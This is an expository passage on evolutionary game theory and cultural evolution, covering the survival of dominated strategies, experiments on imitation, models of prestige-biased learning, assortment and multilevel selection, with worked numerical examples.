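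A strategy that always earns less than one particular alternative can still survive if people do not choose at random whom to observe. In an example by Mertikopoulos and Viossat, people want to learn about a strategy other than their own, so if the first person they meet uses the same strategy, they try once more. They then adopt the strategy they have found with probability proportional to its payoff.

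Let A always earn 10 and B always earn 8. Under this rule, the population settles with one third using B. An A user then finds a B user with probability 5/9, and a B user finds an A user with probability 8/9. The flow from A to B, 2/3 × 5/9 × 8, equals the flow from B to A, 1/3 × 8/9 × 10. Users of the common strategy often meet each other and look again, so they find the rare strategy more often than its share would suggest. B survives as long as it earns more than half as much as A.

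In this example, people can switch to a strategy that earns less. If they switch only to better ones, a population that starts with every strategy present can settle only at a Nash equilibrium. A dominated strategy can then survive only if the population never settles. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2010), in *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Evolutionary Dynamics*, construct such a case from the version of rock–paper–scissors in which a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it. They add a "feeble twin" of scissors, a copy that always earns slightly less.

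Suppose people pick a strategy from the full list and adopt it with a probability that depends on how much better it is than their own. The population keeps cycling. Whenever scissors has a high payoff, the twin's payoff is almost as high, and people are as likely to pick the twin from the list as scissors, however rare the twin is. People switch from the twin to scissors only slowly, because the difference in payoffs is tiny. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that if this difference is small enough, then from most starting states the twin never dies out and its share repeatedly rises above one sixth.

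Their general theorem also covers people who nearly always copy and occasionally choose from the list. They conclude that the results in which dominated strategies disappear depend on exact assumptions. They concede that people who recognise a dominated strategy will avoid it, but doubt that people can always recognise one in games with many strategies and participants.

### How people actually copy

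Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) ran an experiment to measure the rules people use to update their strategies, described in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*. According to a conference abstract on the experiment in *DPG-Verhandlungen*, the proceedings of the German Physical Society, people changed strategy spontaneously more often than many models assume.

*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) describes the data more fully. The 400 participants played a prisoner's dilemma for money in groups of 16, on a virtual 4 × 4 grid whose opposite edges were connected. In each of 25 rounds, a player chose one action to play against all four neighbours, then saw what each neighbour had done and earned. Neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups, while in the other 10 the computer reshuffled the players after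 every round.

In about 75 per cent of decisions, a player's action matched what their most successful neighbour had done in the round before. But that neighbour was almost always a defector, so players who defected for other reasons also appeared to be copying. Grujić and colleagues therefore shuffled the neighbourhoods in the data 10,000 times to remove any real copying. Players matched their most successful neighbour only slightly more often in the original data than in the shuffled data, although the difference was statistically significant.

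A Fermi-type rule fitted some of the behaviour. Players were more likely to switch actions the further they had fallen behind the most successful neighbour who had chosen the other action. However, they also switched when all four neighbours had chosen the same action as they had and there was nobody to copy. These switches became less common over the session but never became rare.

With only two actions, a player who switches because someone else did well looks the same as one who switches out of disappointment with their own result. The data also showed a pattern, called moody conditional cooperation, that a payoff comparison doesn't capture. Players who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated, while players who had just defected were less likely to cooperate if more of their neighbours had.

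Cooperation declined over the session, and keeping the same neighbours made no measurable difference. In simulations with the fitted rules, fixed neighbours did not promote cooperation either, even on much larger grids. In most models where fixed neighbours do promote cooperation, cooperators form clusters and protect one another, but frequent exploration breaks up such clusters.

An older experiment supports the same conclusion. Schlag describes a 1989 study by Marcin Malawski in which groups of five or six people of each type played 200 rounds and saw one other person's action and payoff each round. They clearly reacted to what they saw, but imitation alone could not explain their choices. Malawski preferred the explanation that people keep an action as long as its payoff meets a fixed target.

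Later experiments tested whether watching high earners makes people less cooperative. In 2015, Pieter van den Berg, Lucas Molleman and Franz Weissing sorted people by whether they looked up what most others did or how much others earned, then grouped them by type. In a social dilemma, the groups that looked at the majority cooperated considerably more than the groups that looked at earnings. In 2017, Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West reported public goods games in which information about others never raised contributions, and contributions were lowest when players could see how successful players behaved.

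The linear public goods game shows why such information can be damaging. Contributors earn 0.4 less than non-contributors on average, but 1 less than non-contributors in their own group, because everyone in a group receives the same amount from the pot. A player who looks for the highest earner in the group will find a non-contributor unless everybody contributed.

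## Copying the prestigious

Success-biased copying requires people to see who does well, which is often difficult. Hunters have lucky and unlucky days, so a learner might need months of records to tell a good hunter from a poor one. Noticing whom other learners watch and consult takes much less time. Prestige-biased copying means preferring to learn from people to whom others give attention or deference. Whether it produces the replicator equation depends on what attracts that attention.

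### How deference becomes a cue

The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed in 2001 that prestige evolved because humans learn so much from one another. Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015), in *The Big Man Mechanism*, set out the argument in three steps:

1. Learners rank the people they could copy. Once our ancestors could pick up detailed skills by watching, it paid to be choosy about whom to watch.
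2. Learners pay for access. The most skilled people have limited time, so learners compete for their company by offering help, gifts and praise, and by deferring to them in conversation.
3. Other learners use these payments as a cue. A newcomer who cannot judge skill can still see whom people listen to and imitate.

Prestige is status that people grant by choice, unlike dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it. Dominance is common among social animals, but Henrich and Gil-White thought prestige was probably unique to humans. Henrich and colleagues reported that rankings by prestige and by dominance did not correlate in university sports teams. One person can still have both. The "Big Men" of Melanesia attract a core of followers through skill in gardening, oratory or war, and can then use those followers to pressure outsiders.

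Prestige also differs from observed success. A learner who chooses whom to copy by the number of visitors each gardener gets, rather than the number of yams in each garden, is copying the prestigious rather than the successful. Papers often fail to distinguish the two. Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024), in *Formalising prestige bias*, point out that pioneering "prestige" models, including Henrich and Boyd's, assumed that people copy whoever is successful.

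Nakata and colleagues divide the remaining definitions by the kind of cue. First-order cues are features of the admired person, such as age, confidence, job title or expensive clothes. Second-order cues are other people's behaviour towards that person, such as how many watch or copy them. According to Jiménez and Mesoudi's *Prestige-biased social learning* (2019), first-order cues are easy to read but unreliable, since people can bluff confidence and inherit wealth. They also depend on the audience, since a suit impresses people at a bank but not at a punk club. Second-order cues are harder to fake, and they change as learners change their minds.

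### Influence in place of payoff

To turn any of these cues into an equation, give each person an influence, a number proportional to the chance that a learner picks them. Let wᵢ be the average influence of people who use strategy i, and w̄ the population's average. A learner then picks a user of strategy i with probability xᵢwᵢ/w̄. If people choose someone to copy at rate 1 and drop their old strategy when they do,

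dxᵢ/dt = xᵢwᵢ/w̄ − xᵢ = xᵢ(wᵢ − w̄)/w̄.

Dividing by w̄ changes only the speed, so the shares follow the same path as under

**dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (wᵢ − w̄).**

This is the equation for cultural fitness, where fitness comes from influence. If influence rises linearly with payoff, so that wᵢ = a + k fᵢ with k > 0, then wᵢ − w̄ = k(fᵢ − f̄), and the shares follow the replicator equation.

Influence can also depend on things other than payoff. In the linear public goods game with groups of five, suppose everyone's influence is their payoff plus 2, and contributors get another 0.5 because people admire generosity. Contributors earn 0.4 less than the others, so their influence is 0.1 higher and they take over the population.

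If status has no connection with strategy, it helps a strategy spread only temporarily. Suppose ten people in a group of 100 have influence 10 and the rest have influence 1. Strategy A starts with all ten prestigious people and ten of the others, so it has 20 per cent of the people but 110 of the 190 units of influence. If everyone chooses whom to copy at the same time, in proportion to influence, about 58 per cent end up with A. But the prestigious people have also chosen again, so on average A is now equally common among them and everyone else, and from then on only chance changes the shares. If the ten prestigious people had never changed strategy, A would eventually have taken over, whatever its payoff.

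### When followers attract followers

With second-order cues, influence changes while people are still choosing. Egozi and Ram (2024), in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, model a population in which N newcomers choose one by one among the N members of the previous generation. A person's influence is

α × (success) + (1 − α) × (number of newcomers who have already chosen them),

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on success. Terminology varies even here, since the 2023 preprint by Egozi and Ram calls the second part "influence bias" and uses "prestige" for the combination.

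The process is like repeatedly drawing a coloured ball from an urn and returning it with another of the same colour. Early draws have a lasting effect but do not favour any colour in advance. Egozi and Ram show that the expected number of newcomers who choose a person depends only on that person's relative success, whatever the value of α. If users of trait B are 95 per cent as successful as users of trait A, the share x of A therefore rises by about 0.05x(1 − x) per generation on average, as in the replicator equation.

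The weight α affects how far the actual change strays from this average. The variance of the change is about x(1 − x)/Nₑ, where

Nₑ = αN + (1 − α).

Nₑ is the effective population size, which geneticists use to measure how strongly chance moves gene frequencies. In this respect, a population of a million with α = 0.01 behaves like one of about 10,000, so chance still matters little and the replicator equation remains a good approximation. In small populations, or with α very close to zero, chance can dominate. Egozi and Ram's formula gives these results for trait A in a population of 1,000:

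| weight on success (α) | effective population size | A takes over from one user | A takes over from half the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9.5% | almost always |
| 0.1 | 101 | 1.0% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.16% | 63% |
| close to 0 | 1 | 0.11% | 51% |

In the last row, the first newcomer picks someone more or less at random and all the others follow, so that choice decides the outcome. Egozi and Ram conclude that success bias acts like natural selection and prestige bias like genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies. Strong prestige bias makes the better trait less likely to take over, but speeds up the takeover when it happens.

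Paying attention to follower counts can still help an individual learner. Egozi and Ram also let each newcomer choose the weight α that would bring the copied trait closest to the most successful one. The best weight on success dropped quickly as more newcomers made their choices, and the later ones relied mostly on follower counts. Their errors were much smaller than those of newcomers with any fixed weight. The counts were informative because the early newcomers had assessed success for themselves.

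Nakata and colleagues simulated both kinds of cue in a population of 100 with two equally good traits. In the first-order version, ten people have permanent prestige of 10 and the others have 1. In the second-order version, a person's prestige is the number of times others have chosen them in all steps so far. Influence is prestige raised to a power ξ. After copying, each person switches to the other trait with a small probability, the mutation rate.

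At a mutation rate of 1 in 2,000, one trait spreads to nearly everyone in both versions, and the other trait occasionally replaces it. At a rate of 1 in 100 with ξ = 0.4, neither trait gains a lasting majority in the first-order version. In the second-order version, one trait still dominates for a while before the other abruptly replaces it, because a few people hold most of the prestige and when one of them switches traits, the change spreads to the rest.

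Nakata and colleagues attribute the contrast to how unequal prestige is, not to whether it changes over time. They expect that permanent prestige would produce the same abrupt changes as follower counts if it were more unequal. A calculation supports their explanation. At ξ = 0.4, ten times the prestige brings only 2.5 times the influence, so the first-order population has about as much random variation as 87 people with equal influence.

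Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, simulated 400 people who copy one another's beliefs. A person with prestige P has influence (1 + P)ˢ, where s is the learners' sensitivity to prestige. Prestige comes from having followers and fades with time. When distance does not affect whom people copy, influence is fairly evenly spread at low values of s but becomes highly unequal above about 1.25. At 1.5 and above, everyone ends up deferring to one person. If people give less weight to those who are far away, several local leaders can coexist.

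### Leaders in a public goods game

In the models above, prestige adds randomness or replaces payoffs. Henrich and colleagues show that it can also change the payoffs, because followers of the same leader come to behave alike.

The model uses a linear public goods game played in randomly formed groups of n people, each with one leader. A contribution costs c and produces a benefit b, which the group shares equally, so a contributor's net cost is C = c − b/n. Children learn whether to contribute from the previous generation, in proportion to payoffs. In the game, the leader acts first. Each follower then copies the leader's choice with probability p and otherwise does what they learned as a child. In the basic version, followers permanently adopt what they copied and pass it on.

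A leader and a follower are alike through copying with probability p. Two followers are alike through copying only if both copied the leader, which has probability p². Compared with a non-contributor in the same position, a contributing leader can therefore expect (n − 1)p more contributors among the others, and a contributing follower p + (n − 2)p² more. Each brings b/n. Averaging over the leader and the n − 1 followers, contributors earn more than non-contributors if

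(b/n) · ((n − 1)/n) · (2p + (n − 2)p²) > C.

In large groups the leader is only one person among many, and the condition becomes

**b p² > c.**

Here p² is the assortment, or how much more often than by chance people meet others with their own strategy. At p = 0.5 it is 0.25, so the benefit has to be more than four times the cost. Henrich and colleagues compare this level of assortment to that of a group of half-brothers. Unlike relatives, these people do not need to seek each other out, because the groups form at random and their members become alike afterwards.

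In the public goods game used earlier, c is 1, b is 3 and groups have five members, so the net cost is 0.4. With p = 0.5, a contributing leader can expect two more contributors than a non-contributing leader, worth 1.2, and is 0.8 ahead after the net cost. A contributing follower can expect 1.25 more, worth 0.75, and is 0.35 ahead. The average lead is 0.44, so

dx/dt = 0.44x(1 − x)

where the same game without leaders gave −0.4x(1 − x). Contributors now take over from any mixed start.

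This does not require leaders to be generous. Followers copy a leader who contributes nothing just as readily, but that leader's whole group then earns little, and few children learn from its members.

People may also follow a leader only for the moment and later return to what they learned as children. In that case, followers who contribute because of the leader pay the cost without becoming contributors themselves. The assumptions of the model give these minimum values of p for contributors to spread, when c is 1 and b is 3:

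| group size | followers keep what they copied | followers revert afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 50% |
| 10 | 46% | 78% |
| 20 | 52% | 89% |
| 100 | 57% | 98% |
| very large | 58% | contributors never spread |

In the right-hand column, only the leader's behaviour reflects a habit that the next generation can learn, and leaders are a tiny fraction of a large group. If followers keep what they copied with probability s, the assortment among followers in large groups is sp², or about 0.25 at p = 0.7 and s = 0.5. Henrich and colleagues conclude that lasting learning is crucial and that mere obedience, whether from respect or fear, contributes little. They suggest this is why high-ranking apes and monkeys do not generate much cooperation.

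Henrich and colleagues find that once everyone contributes, evolution neither favours nor disfavours followers who ignore the leader, because a person who doesn't copy the leader has already learned as a child to contribute. If the ability to tell this situation apart from others in which copying is useful lowers fitness even slightly, evolution would then preserve the habit of copying. Evolution may also favour more generous leaders, since leaders share in the contributions that their example brings about. If the same genes sometimes make followers more generous too, this happens only in small groups, where fewer followers lose out for each leader who benefits.

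The model leaves out rivalry between leaders, the chance that popular leaders attract larger groups, and punishment. It also treats p as independent of group size. A leader may be harder to follow in a large group, but a large crowd is also a sign of prestige and could make people more likely to copy.

### Do people follow prestige cues?

Henrich and colleagues describe an experiment in which players took a trivia quiz and some then received gold stars, ribbons and applause. The players thought the stars rewarded good answers, but the experimenters had in effect given them out at random. Pairs of one starred and one unstarred player then played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moved first.

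| | starred player first | unstarred player first |
|---|---|---|
| first player cooperated | 55% | 33% |
| second player copied the first | 45% | 30% |

Pairs earned 80 per cent more when the starred player went first, so the stars mattered. But every pair had one starred and one unstarred player, so we cannot tell from the copying rates whether unstarred players followed more readily than usual or starred players less readily. Starred players were not generally more generous, since they cooperated only 13 per cent of the time when they moved second.

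Children respond to simpler cues, such as whether bystanders pay attention to an adult. In a 2012 study by Maciej Chudek and colleagues, three- and four-year-olds saw bystanders attend to one of two adults. Egozi and Ram report that the odds of learning from that adult were more than twice as high. Reviewers disagree about whether the effect carries over from one area to another. According to Henrich and colleagues, bystanders' attention to an adult's use of an object made children 13 times as likely to copy that adult's use of a different object and four times as likely to copy the adult's food or drink choices. Jiménez and Mesoudi read the same study as evidence that the effect stays within the area in which the adult received attention.

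In *Adult Learners in a Novel Environment Use Prestige-Biased Social Learning*, Atkisson, O'Brien and Mesoudi (2012) had 113 students design virtual arrowheads and hunt with them for calories. Students could change their design themselves or copy one of five others, after seeing how long each of four other players had supposedly looked at it. A computer made up both the players and the viewing times. Each extra second of viewing raised the odds that a student would learn from an arrowhead by about 2 to 5 per cent, although the effect was statistically significant for only two of the four arrowheads tested.

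In the last of three seasons, students could also see real hunting scores. Atkisson and colleagues found that viewing times and scores predicted the students' choices equally well, and concluded that people used both to the same degree, although the viewing times were random. But the students may have used neither very much, because a statistical model with both kinds of information predicted choices hardly better than a model with either one alone. Since the viewing times were unrelated to the scores, the combined model should have been clearly better if both had influenced the choices.

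Morgan and colleagues ran a much larger test with 800 people, recruited online in groups of ten. Participants saw 80 blue and yellow dots for one second and judged which colour was more common. After ten rounds alone, they played 40 rounds in which they also had to choose a group member to copy. A table showed how often others had copied each member and how accurate that member had been in the last 1, 3, 5 or 10 rounds, depending on the group. Participants earned money for correct answers, including copied ones.

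People's sensitivity to prestige, the exponent s, came out at 2.76. At that value, someone with twice as many followers has almost seven times as much influence from prestige, which is well within the range where the simulations produce a few dominant leaders. The groups did become unequal, though less so than in the simulations, partly because participants also looked at accuracy:

| rounds of accuracy shown | weight on prestige relative to accuracy |
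|---|---|
| 1 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.40 |

This fits the idea that people use prestige as a substitute for information about success when that information is poor. However, participants relied most on prestige when it was the least reliable guide to skill. In groups that saw ten rounds of accuracy, people with more followers were clearly more accurate. In groups that saw one round, the relationship was weak and uncertain, and several unskilled participants gained many followers. Morgan and colleagues note that prestige may still have been a better guide than a single round's result.

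Morgan and colleagues also simulated how sensitivity to prestige would evolve in such a task, and the sensitivity settled at around 3, close to the measured value. The evolved learners always gave more weight to prestige than to accuracy, but the participants did so only when they saw a single round. Morgan and colleagues suggest that people have learned to discount prestige because irrelevant things can distort it outside the laboratory.

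### Does prestige track skill?

Field studies give mixed evidence on whether prestige goes to skilled people. Among the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, men with a good reputation as hunters did better on tests of archery, bow strength and knowledge of animal calls, but not eyesight. Among the Tsimane in the Bolivian Amazon, one study found that knowledge of medicinal plants was not associated with prestige. Another found that good hunters earned respect, but influence over the whole community went to people with schooling and fluent Spanish. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that when a society changes, people can continue to respect skills that no longer matter much.

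They also warn that many studies measure something other than prestige or skill. The Tsimane plant study asked villagers to name important men, and 72 per cent of the answers were people in formal positions. Studies in Fiji used perceived knowledge instead of testing what people knew. Perceived knowledge does affect whom people choose to learn from. According to Henrich and colleagues, Fijian villagers were seven times as likely to want to learn about yams from someone they considered the best yam grower, and two to three times as likely to want to learn from that person about fishing or medicinal plants.

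People seem to ignore prestige when they can judge for themselves. In a study by Alberto Acerbi and Jamshid Tehrani, participants liked quotations equally well whether they were attributed to Vincent van Gogh or to an invented Winston Perkins. Jiménez and Mesoudi call the evidence for prestige-biased learning mixed and expect such learning mainly when a task is difficult and matters to the learner.

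### Copying the hairstyle too

Admirers also pick up irrelevant habits, as in the earlier example of skilled hunters who smoked. The review *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* gives the example of the French footballer Kylian Mbappé. Copying him is easier than finding out which training made him good, but a fan may copy irrelevant traits such as his haircut. Some successes depend on things that cannot be copied, such as having rich parents.

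Henrich and colleagues reply that learners usually cannot tell which traits matter, so copying all of a prestigious person's traits is sensible. In their example, the best hunter in a community leaves early, eats a lot of carrots, says a prayer before shooting, puts charcoal on his face and adds a third feather to his arrows. He may not know himself which of these habits help. People who copy only what they understand would miss useful techniques that nobody can explain.

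The strength of this reply depends on how much the useless habits reduce a learner's payoff. Suppose the early start and the third feather each add 5, the other three habits add nothing, and keeping up any habit subtracts 0.5. A learner who copies everything gains 7.5, while one who copies only the early start, because its benefit is obvious, gains 4.5. If one of the useless habits is harmful and subtracts 8 instead, copying everything gains nothing. Bundled copying therefore makes sense when harmful habits are rare among admired people or easy to recognise.

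Children copy pointless actions, but it is less clear that prestige is the reason. In one experiment, five-year-olds who wanted a sticker from a box copied more unnecessary steps from their head teacher than from a researcher or a stranger. A later study used unfamiliar adults without authority and found that children copied pointless steps just as often from an adult whom bystanders had ignored as from one whom bystanders had watched.

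Prestige can also become detached from skill. Nakata and colleagues describe a 2008 model by Ihara in which behaviour that raises people's status but lowers their number of children spreads because others imitate high-status people. They note that this model, like others with fixed prestige, assumes the mismatch between status and success from the start and so cannot explain how it arises. Jiménez and Mesoudi think copying many of a person's traits together was probably safer in small societies, where admired people lived nearby and were often good at several useful things. A young person who copies a distant celebrity online has less reason to expect the celebrity's habits to be useful at home.

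## Populations divided into groups

In most of the models so far, people meet at random. But people spend much of their time with relatives, neighbours and colleagues, who tend to behave like them. Cooperative people therefore meet each other more often than they would at random.

### Meeting one's own type

Suppose that helping someone costs the helper c and gives the other person b. With probability a, each person meets someone of their own type, and otherwise a random member of the population. The number a is the assortment. If a share x of the population helps, the expected payoffs are

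- for a helper, b(a + (1 − a)x) − c
- for a non-helper, b(1 − a)x

The difference is ab − c at every x, so dx/dt = x(1 − x)(ab − c), and helpers spread exactly when **ab > c**. If helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, helpers take over when a is above one third and die out when it is below. Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule, after William Hamilton, who derived it for relatives, with genetic relatedness in place of a. The leaders in the public goods game with prestige had the same effect because they made their followers alike.

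Henrich (2003), in *Cultural group selection, coevolutionary processes and large-scale cooperation*, argues that every explanation of altruism works only to the extent that being an altruist predicts having altruistic partners. One therefore has to ask what keeps this assortment high. If 80 per cent of those an animal helps are full siblings and the rest are unrelated, the assortment a is about 0.4 while altruists are rare, and helping spreads if the benefit to the recipient is more than 2.5 times the cost to the helper. The green beard thought experiment shows how assortment can fail. A gene gives its bearers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one, so assortment is perfect until a mutant grows the beard without helping. The mutant spreads because it receives help without giving any, and the beard stops predicting who will help.

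In many games, the benefit of cooperating depends on what the partner does, so no single threshold of a determines whether cooperators take over. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a cooperator's payoff minus a defector's is 3a − 1 − (1 − a)x, which shrinks as cooperators spread. Cooperators die out if a is below one third and take over if it is above one half. Between these values the two types coexist. When a is 0.4, for example, cooperators make up a third of the population.

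### Losing in every group and gaining overall

For example, a population might consist of two groups of 100 people, one with 80 cooperators and the other with 20. Each defector leaves 1 + 5 × (the group's share of cooperators) copies, and each cooperator leaves one fewer.

| | first group | second group | both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperators before | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
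| copies per cooperator | 4 | 1 | 3.4 on average |
| copies per defector | 5 | 2 | 2.6 on average |
| cooperators after | 320 of 420 (76%) | 20 of 180 (11%) | 340 of 600 (57%) |

Cooperators do worse than defectors in both groups, so their share falls in both. Their share of the whole population still rises, because most cooperators live in the group that grows faster. On average, a cooperator lives in a group with 68 per cent cooperators and a defector in one with 32 per cent, so the assortment, the difference between these shares, is 0.36. Cooperating lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 and yields 5 for the group. The assortment times the group's gain is 0.36 × 5 = 1.8, which is more than the cooperator's loss of 1.

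The Price equation separates the two effects. If wⱼ is the average number of copies that members of group j leave, xⱼ the group's share of cooperators and w̄ the average number of copies in the whole population, then

w̄ × (change in the overall share) = Cov(wⱼ, xⱼ) + E(wⱼ × change in xⱼ),

where Cov is the covariance across groups and E the average. The first term is selection between groups and the second, in this example, is selection within them. Suppose first that the groups grew to 420 and 180 members but kept their original shares. Cooperators would then make up 62 per cent of the population, a gain of 12 percentage points. The fall in cooperators' share within each group takes away 5.3 points, which leaves a gain of 6.7.

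The gain does not last if the groups are left alone. The overall share of cooperators peaks at about 64 per cent in the third generation. By then, almost everyone belongs to the first group, where the share of cooperators is falling. By the sixth generation, the overall share is below 50 per cent. Selection between groups depends on differences between them, so a lasting gain requires some process that renews those differences.

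Migration quickly removes the differences between groups. Henrich imagines a group of only altruists and a group of only egoists that exchange 5 per cent of their members per generation. Migration alone cuts the difference between them by a tenth each generation. After four generations, more than half of the variation is within the groups, where selection works against altruists. This is the main reason most biologists doubt that group selection on genes often produces altruism.

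Separating selection within groups from selection between groups is a way of dividing up a change, so it can also describe processes that usually have other names. Henrich applies this split to tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then repeating the partner's last move. Within a pair, a tit-for-tat player never earns more than its partner. But two such players together earn more than other pairs, and in his example the between-pair part outweighs the within-pair part when partners stay together for more than two rounds. Kin selection can also be described this way.

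Smith (2020) writes in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* that the translation causes confusion over the word "altruism". In a public goods game with five players and a multiplier of 6, each contribution of 1 returns 1.2 to the contributor, a net gain of 0.2, but contributors still earn less than the non-contributors in their group. People who think in terms of groups call this weak altruism, while people who think in terms of kin selection do not call it altruism. Smith notes that the two approaches predict the same change in shares when costs and benefits are additive. Researchers still dispute whether the approaches are equivalent in other games, such as the prisoner's dilemma above.

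### The replicator equation at two levels

With many large groups, one can write a single equation for the whole process. Let u(x) be the density of groups in which a share x cooperates, so that u is high at values of x that are common among groups. Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, give the equation, here in the notation used so far:

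∂u/∂t = −∂/∂x [ x(1 − x)(f_C(x) − f_D(x)) u ] + λ u ( f̄(x) − F )

The first term changes each group according to its own replicator equation, which in the prisoner's dilemma moves the group towards universal defection. The second term is a replicator equation in which whole groups take the place of strategies. A group with average payoff f̄(x) produces copies of itself, which replace other groups at random, and its type becomes more common if f̄(x) exceeds F, the average over all groups. In a human population, replacement could mean that one group adopts the habits of another.

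The number λ measures how strong competition between groups is compared with competition within them. According to *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* (2021), it combines how often groups replace one another with how strongly payoffs matter at each level. Without selection within groups, the population would eventually concentrate at the group composition with the highest average payoff (*The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games*, 2018).

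The outcome also depends on how many groups start close to full cooperation, which a number θ describes. The fraction of groups in which the share of defectors is below a small value ε is roughly proportional to ε^θ. If all compositions are equally common at the start, θ is 1 and a tenth of the groups have fewer than 10 per cent defectors. If θ is 2, the fraction can be as low as one in a hundred.

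A short argument gives the long-run result. Write s for the temptation, f_D(1) − f_C(1), which is a lone defector's lead in a group of cooperators. In nearly cooperative groups, the share of defectors grows at the rate s, so the number of groups that are still nearly cooperative shrinks at the rate θs. Those groups also multiply at the rate λ(f̄(1) − F). The two rates balance when

F = f̄(1) − θs/λ.

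The average payoff F cannot fall below f̄(0), the payoff in a group of defectors. Cooperation therefore survives only if λ is above the threshold

λ* = θs / (f̄(1) − f̄(0)).

Below the threshold, every group ends up with defectors only. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the temptation is 2, and a cooperative group earns 2 more per person than a group of defectors, so the threshold equals θ:

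| strength of group competition (λ) | long-run payoff, θ = 1 | long-run payoff, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 2.98 | 2.96 |

Full cooperation would give a payoff of 3. When cooperation survives, the temptation to defect still lowers the payoff by θs/λ, and this shortfall disappears only in the limit of infinitely strong group competition.

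In some games, even infinitely strong competition between groups does not produce the mix of cooperators and defectors with the highest average payoff. Suppose two cooperators earn 0.5 each, two defectors earn 0 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator −1. A group's average payoff is highest, at 0.67, when two thirds of its members cooperate. But the population's long-run average payoff cannot exceed 0.5, the payoff in a fully cooperative group. As λ grows, the groups concentrate at one third cooperators, where the average payoff is also 0.5. Cooney and colleagues call this the shadow of lower-level selection.

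Assortment and group competition usually reinforce each other. When helping costs c and gives b, cooperation in a single group with assortment of 0.2 requires b to be at least 5 times c. If λ equals θ, group competition without assortment lowers the required ratio b/c to 2, and both together lower it to about 1.7. However, a structure that helps cooperators in a single group can hurt them when groups compete. Cooney and colleagues consider people who interact only with k neighbours. A person who drops a strategy copies a neighbour, preferring high earners. In one large group, b must exceed k times c, so cooperators do best with few neighbours. But if λ is four times θ, limiting people to three neighbours raises the required ratio from 1.25 to 1.32.

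When there are only a few groups, their size and number matter too. For the prisoner's dilemma above, the required strength of competition between groups, relative to competition within them, is about 0.4 with 20 groups of ten people and 1.8 with ten groups of 20, according to a formula that Cooney and colleagues give for finite populations.

All this assumes that cooperative groups gain from competing with others. In the models of *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026), where people can cooperate to any degree, selection works against cooperation at both levels unless the population has a spatial structure. But cooperators who live next to one another also compete with each other, which can cancel the benefit of each other's help. The review *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* notes that a similar cancellation between groups makes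 costly cooperation harder to evolve but not impossible.

### Copying only within one's own group

Populations can also play the same game together while people copy only members of their own population. Bousseyroux and colleagues study two populations that play the optional public goods game in randomly drawn groups of seven, with a multiplier of 4 and a payoff of 1 for loners. Each strategy has the same expected payoff in both populations, but people compare earnings only within their own population, so each population follows its own replicator equation with its own average payoff.

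The rule for ratios implies that the ratio of cooperators to defectors changes at the same relative rate in both populations. If it is twice as high in one population as in the other, it stays twice as high. The same holds for the ratio of cooperators to loners, and these two constant factors determine the outcome.

With a single population, the shares go round in closed loops. With two, there are three possibilities:

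- The shares settle. For each strategy, divide its share in one population by its share in the other. Bousseyroux and colleagues find in numerical calculations that the paths converge if the result is highest for cooperators and lowest for loners.
- The shares keep cycling. This happens, for example, if the ratio of cooperators to defectors is the same in both populations.
- The shares spiral outwards, and each strategy in turn comes close to taking over.

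Linearising the equations gives a simpler description of the dynamics near the rest point. Paths spiral inwards if participants cooperate more in the population where more people take part in the game, and outwards if they cooperate less there.

In one of their examples, the larger population has 70 per cent of all the people and starts with 20 per cent cooperators, 14 per cent defectors and 66 per cent loners. The smaller one starts with 55, 10 and 35 per cent. The shares converge:

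| | cooperators | defectors | loners |
|---|---|---|---|
| larger population | 11% | 39% | 50% |
| smaller population | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| everyone together | 19% | 37% | 44% |

The last row would be the same for any starting shares that lead to convergence. At a rest point, cooperators and defectors must both earn what loners earn, and their payoffs depend only on the shares in the two populations combined. Those combined shares are therefore the same as at the rest point of a single population, so confining copying to groups can steady cooperation but does not increase it. It cannot steady cooperation if almost everyone in one population starts with the same strategy, because the fixed ratios preserve that imbalance.

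### Cultural group selection

If people sometimes copy members of other groups, or if groups displace one another, entire sets of customs can compete. Cultural group selection is the idea that competition between groups with different customs has favoured customs that benefit the group, and that this explains why humans cooperate in large numbers with non-relatives. Henrich points out that kin selection explains cooperation only among close relatives and that reciprocity fails in groups of more than about ten. Both also operate in other mammals, which do not cooperate on a human scale.

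The theory needs differences between groups that survive migration, which is possible when a game has more than one stable state. Suppose everyone in one group hunts stags and everyone in another hunts hares, with payoffs as before. If 5 per cent of the stag hunters are swapped for hare hunters per unit of time, the group still keeps about 93 per cent stag hunters, because the newcomers earn less there and switch. If more than 6.25 per cent are swapped, stag hunting collapses. In the linear public goods game, non-contributors earn more than contributors in every group, so contributing is not stable in any of them.

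Henrich argues that human learning creates many more stable states. Conformist copying makes newcomers adopt the local custom, as does copying successful people with similar dress or language. Punishment lowers the payoffs of those who break the rules, and people's wish to fit in has a similar effect. These forces make members of a group alike and keep groups different, whereas migration has the opposite effect on genes. But if people also copy the successful, conformity alone protects cooperation only when it is strong, as the earlier example of conformist learning in a public goods game showed.

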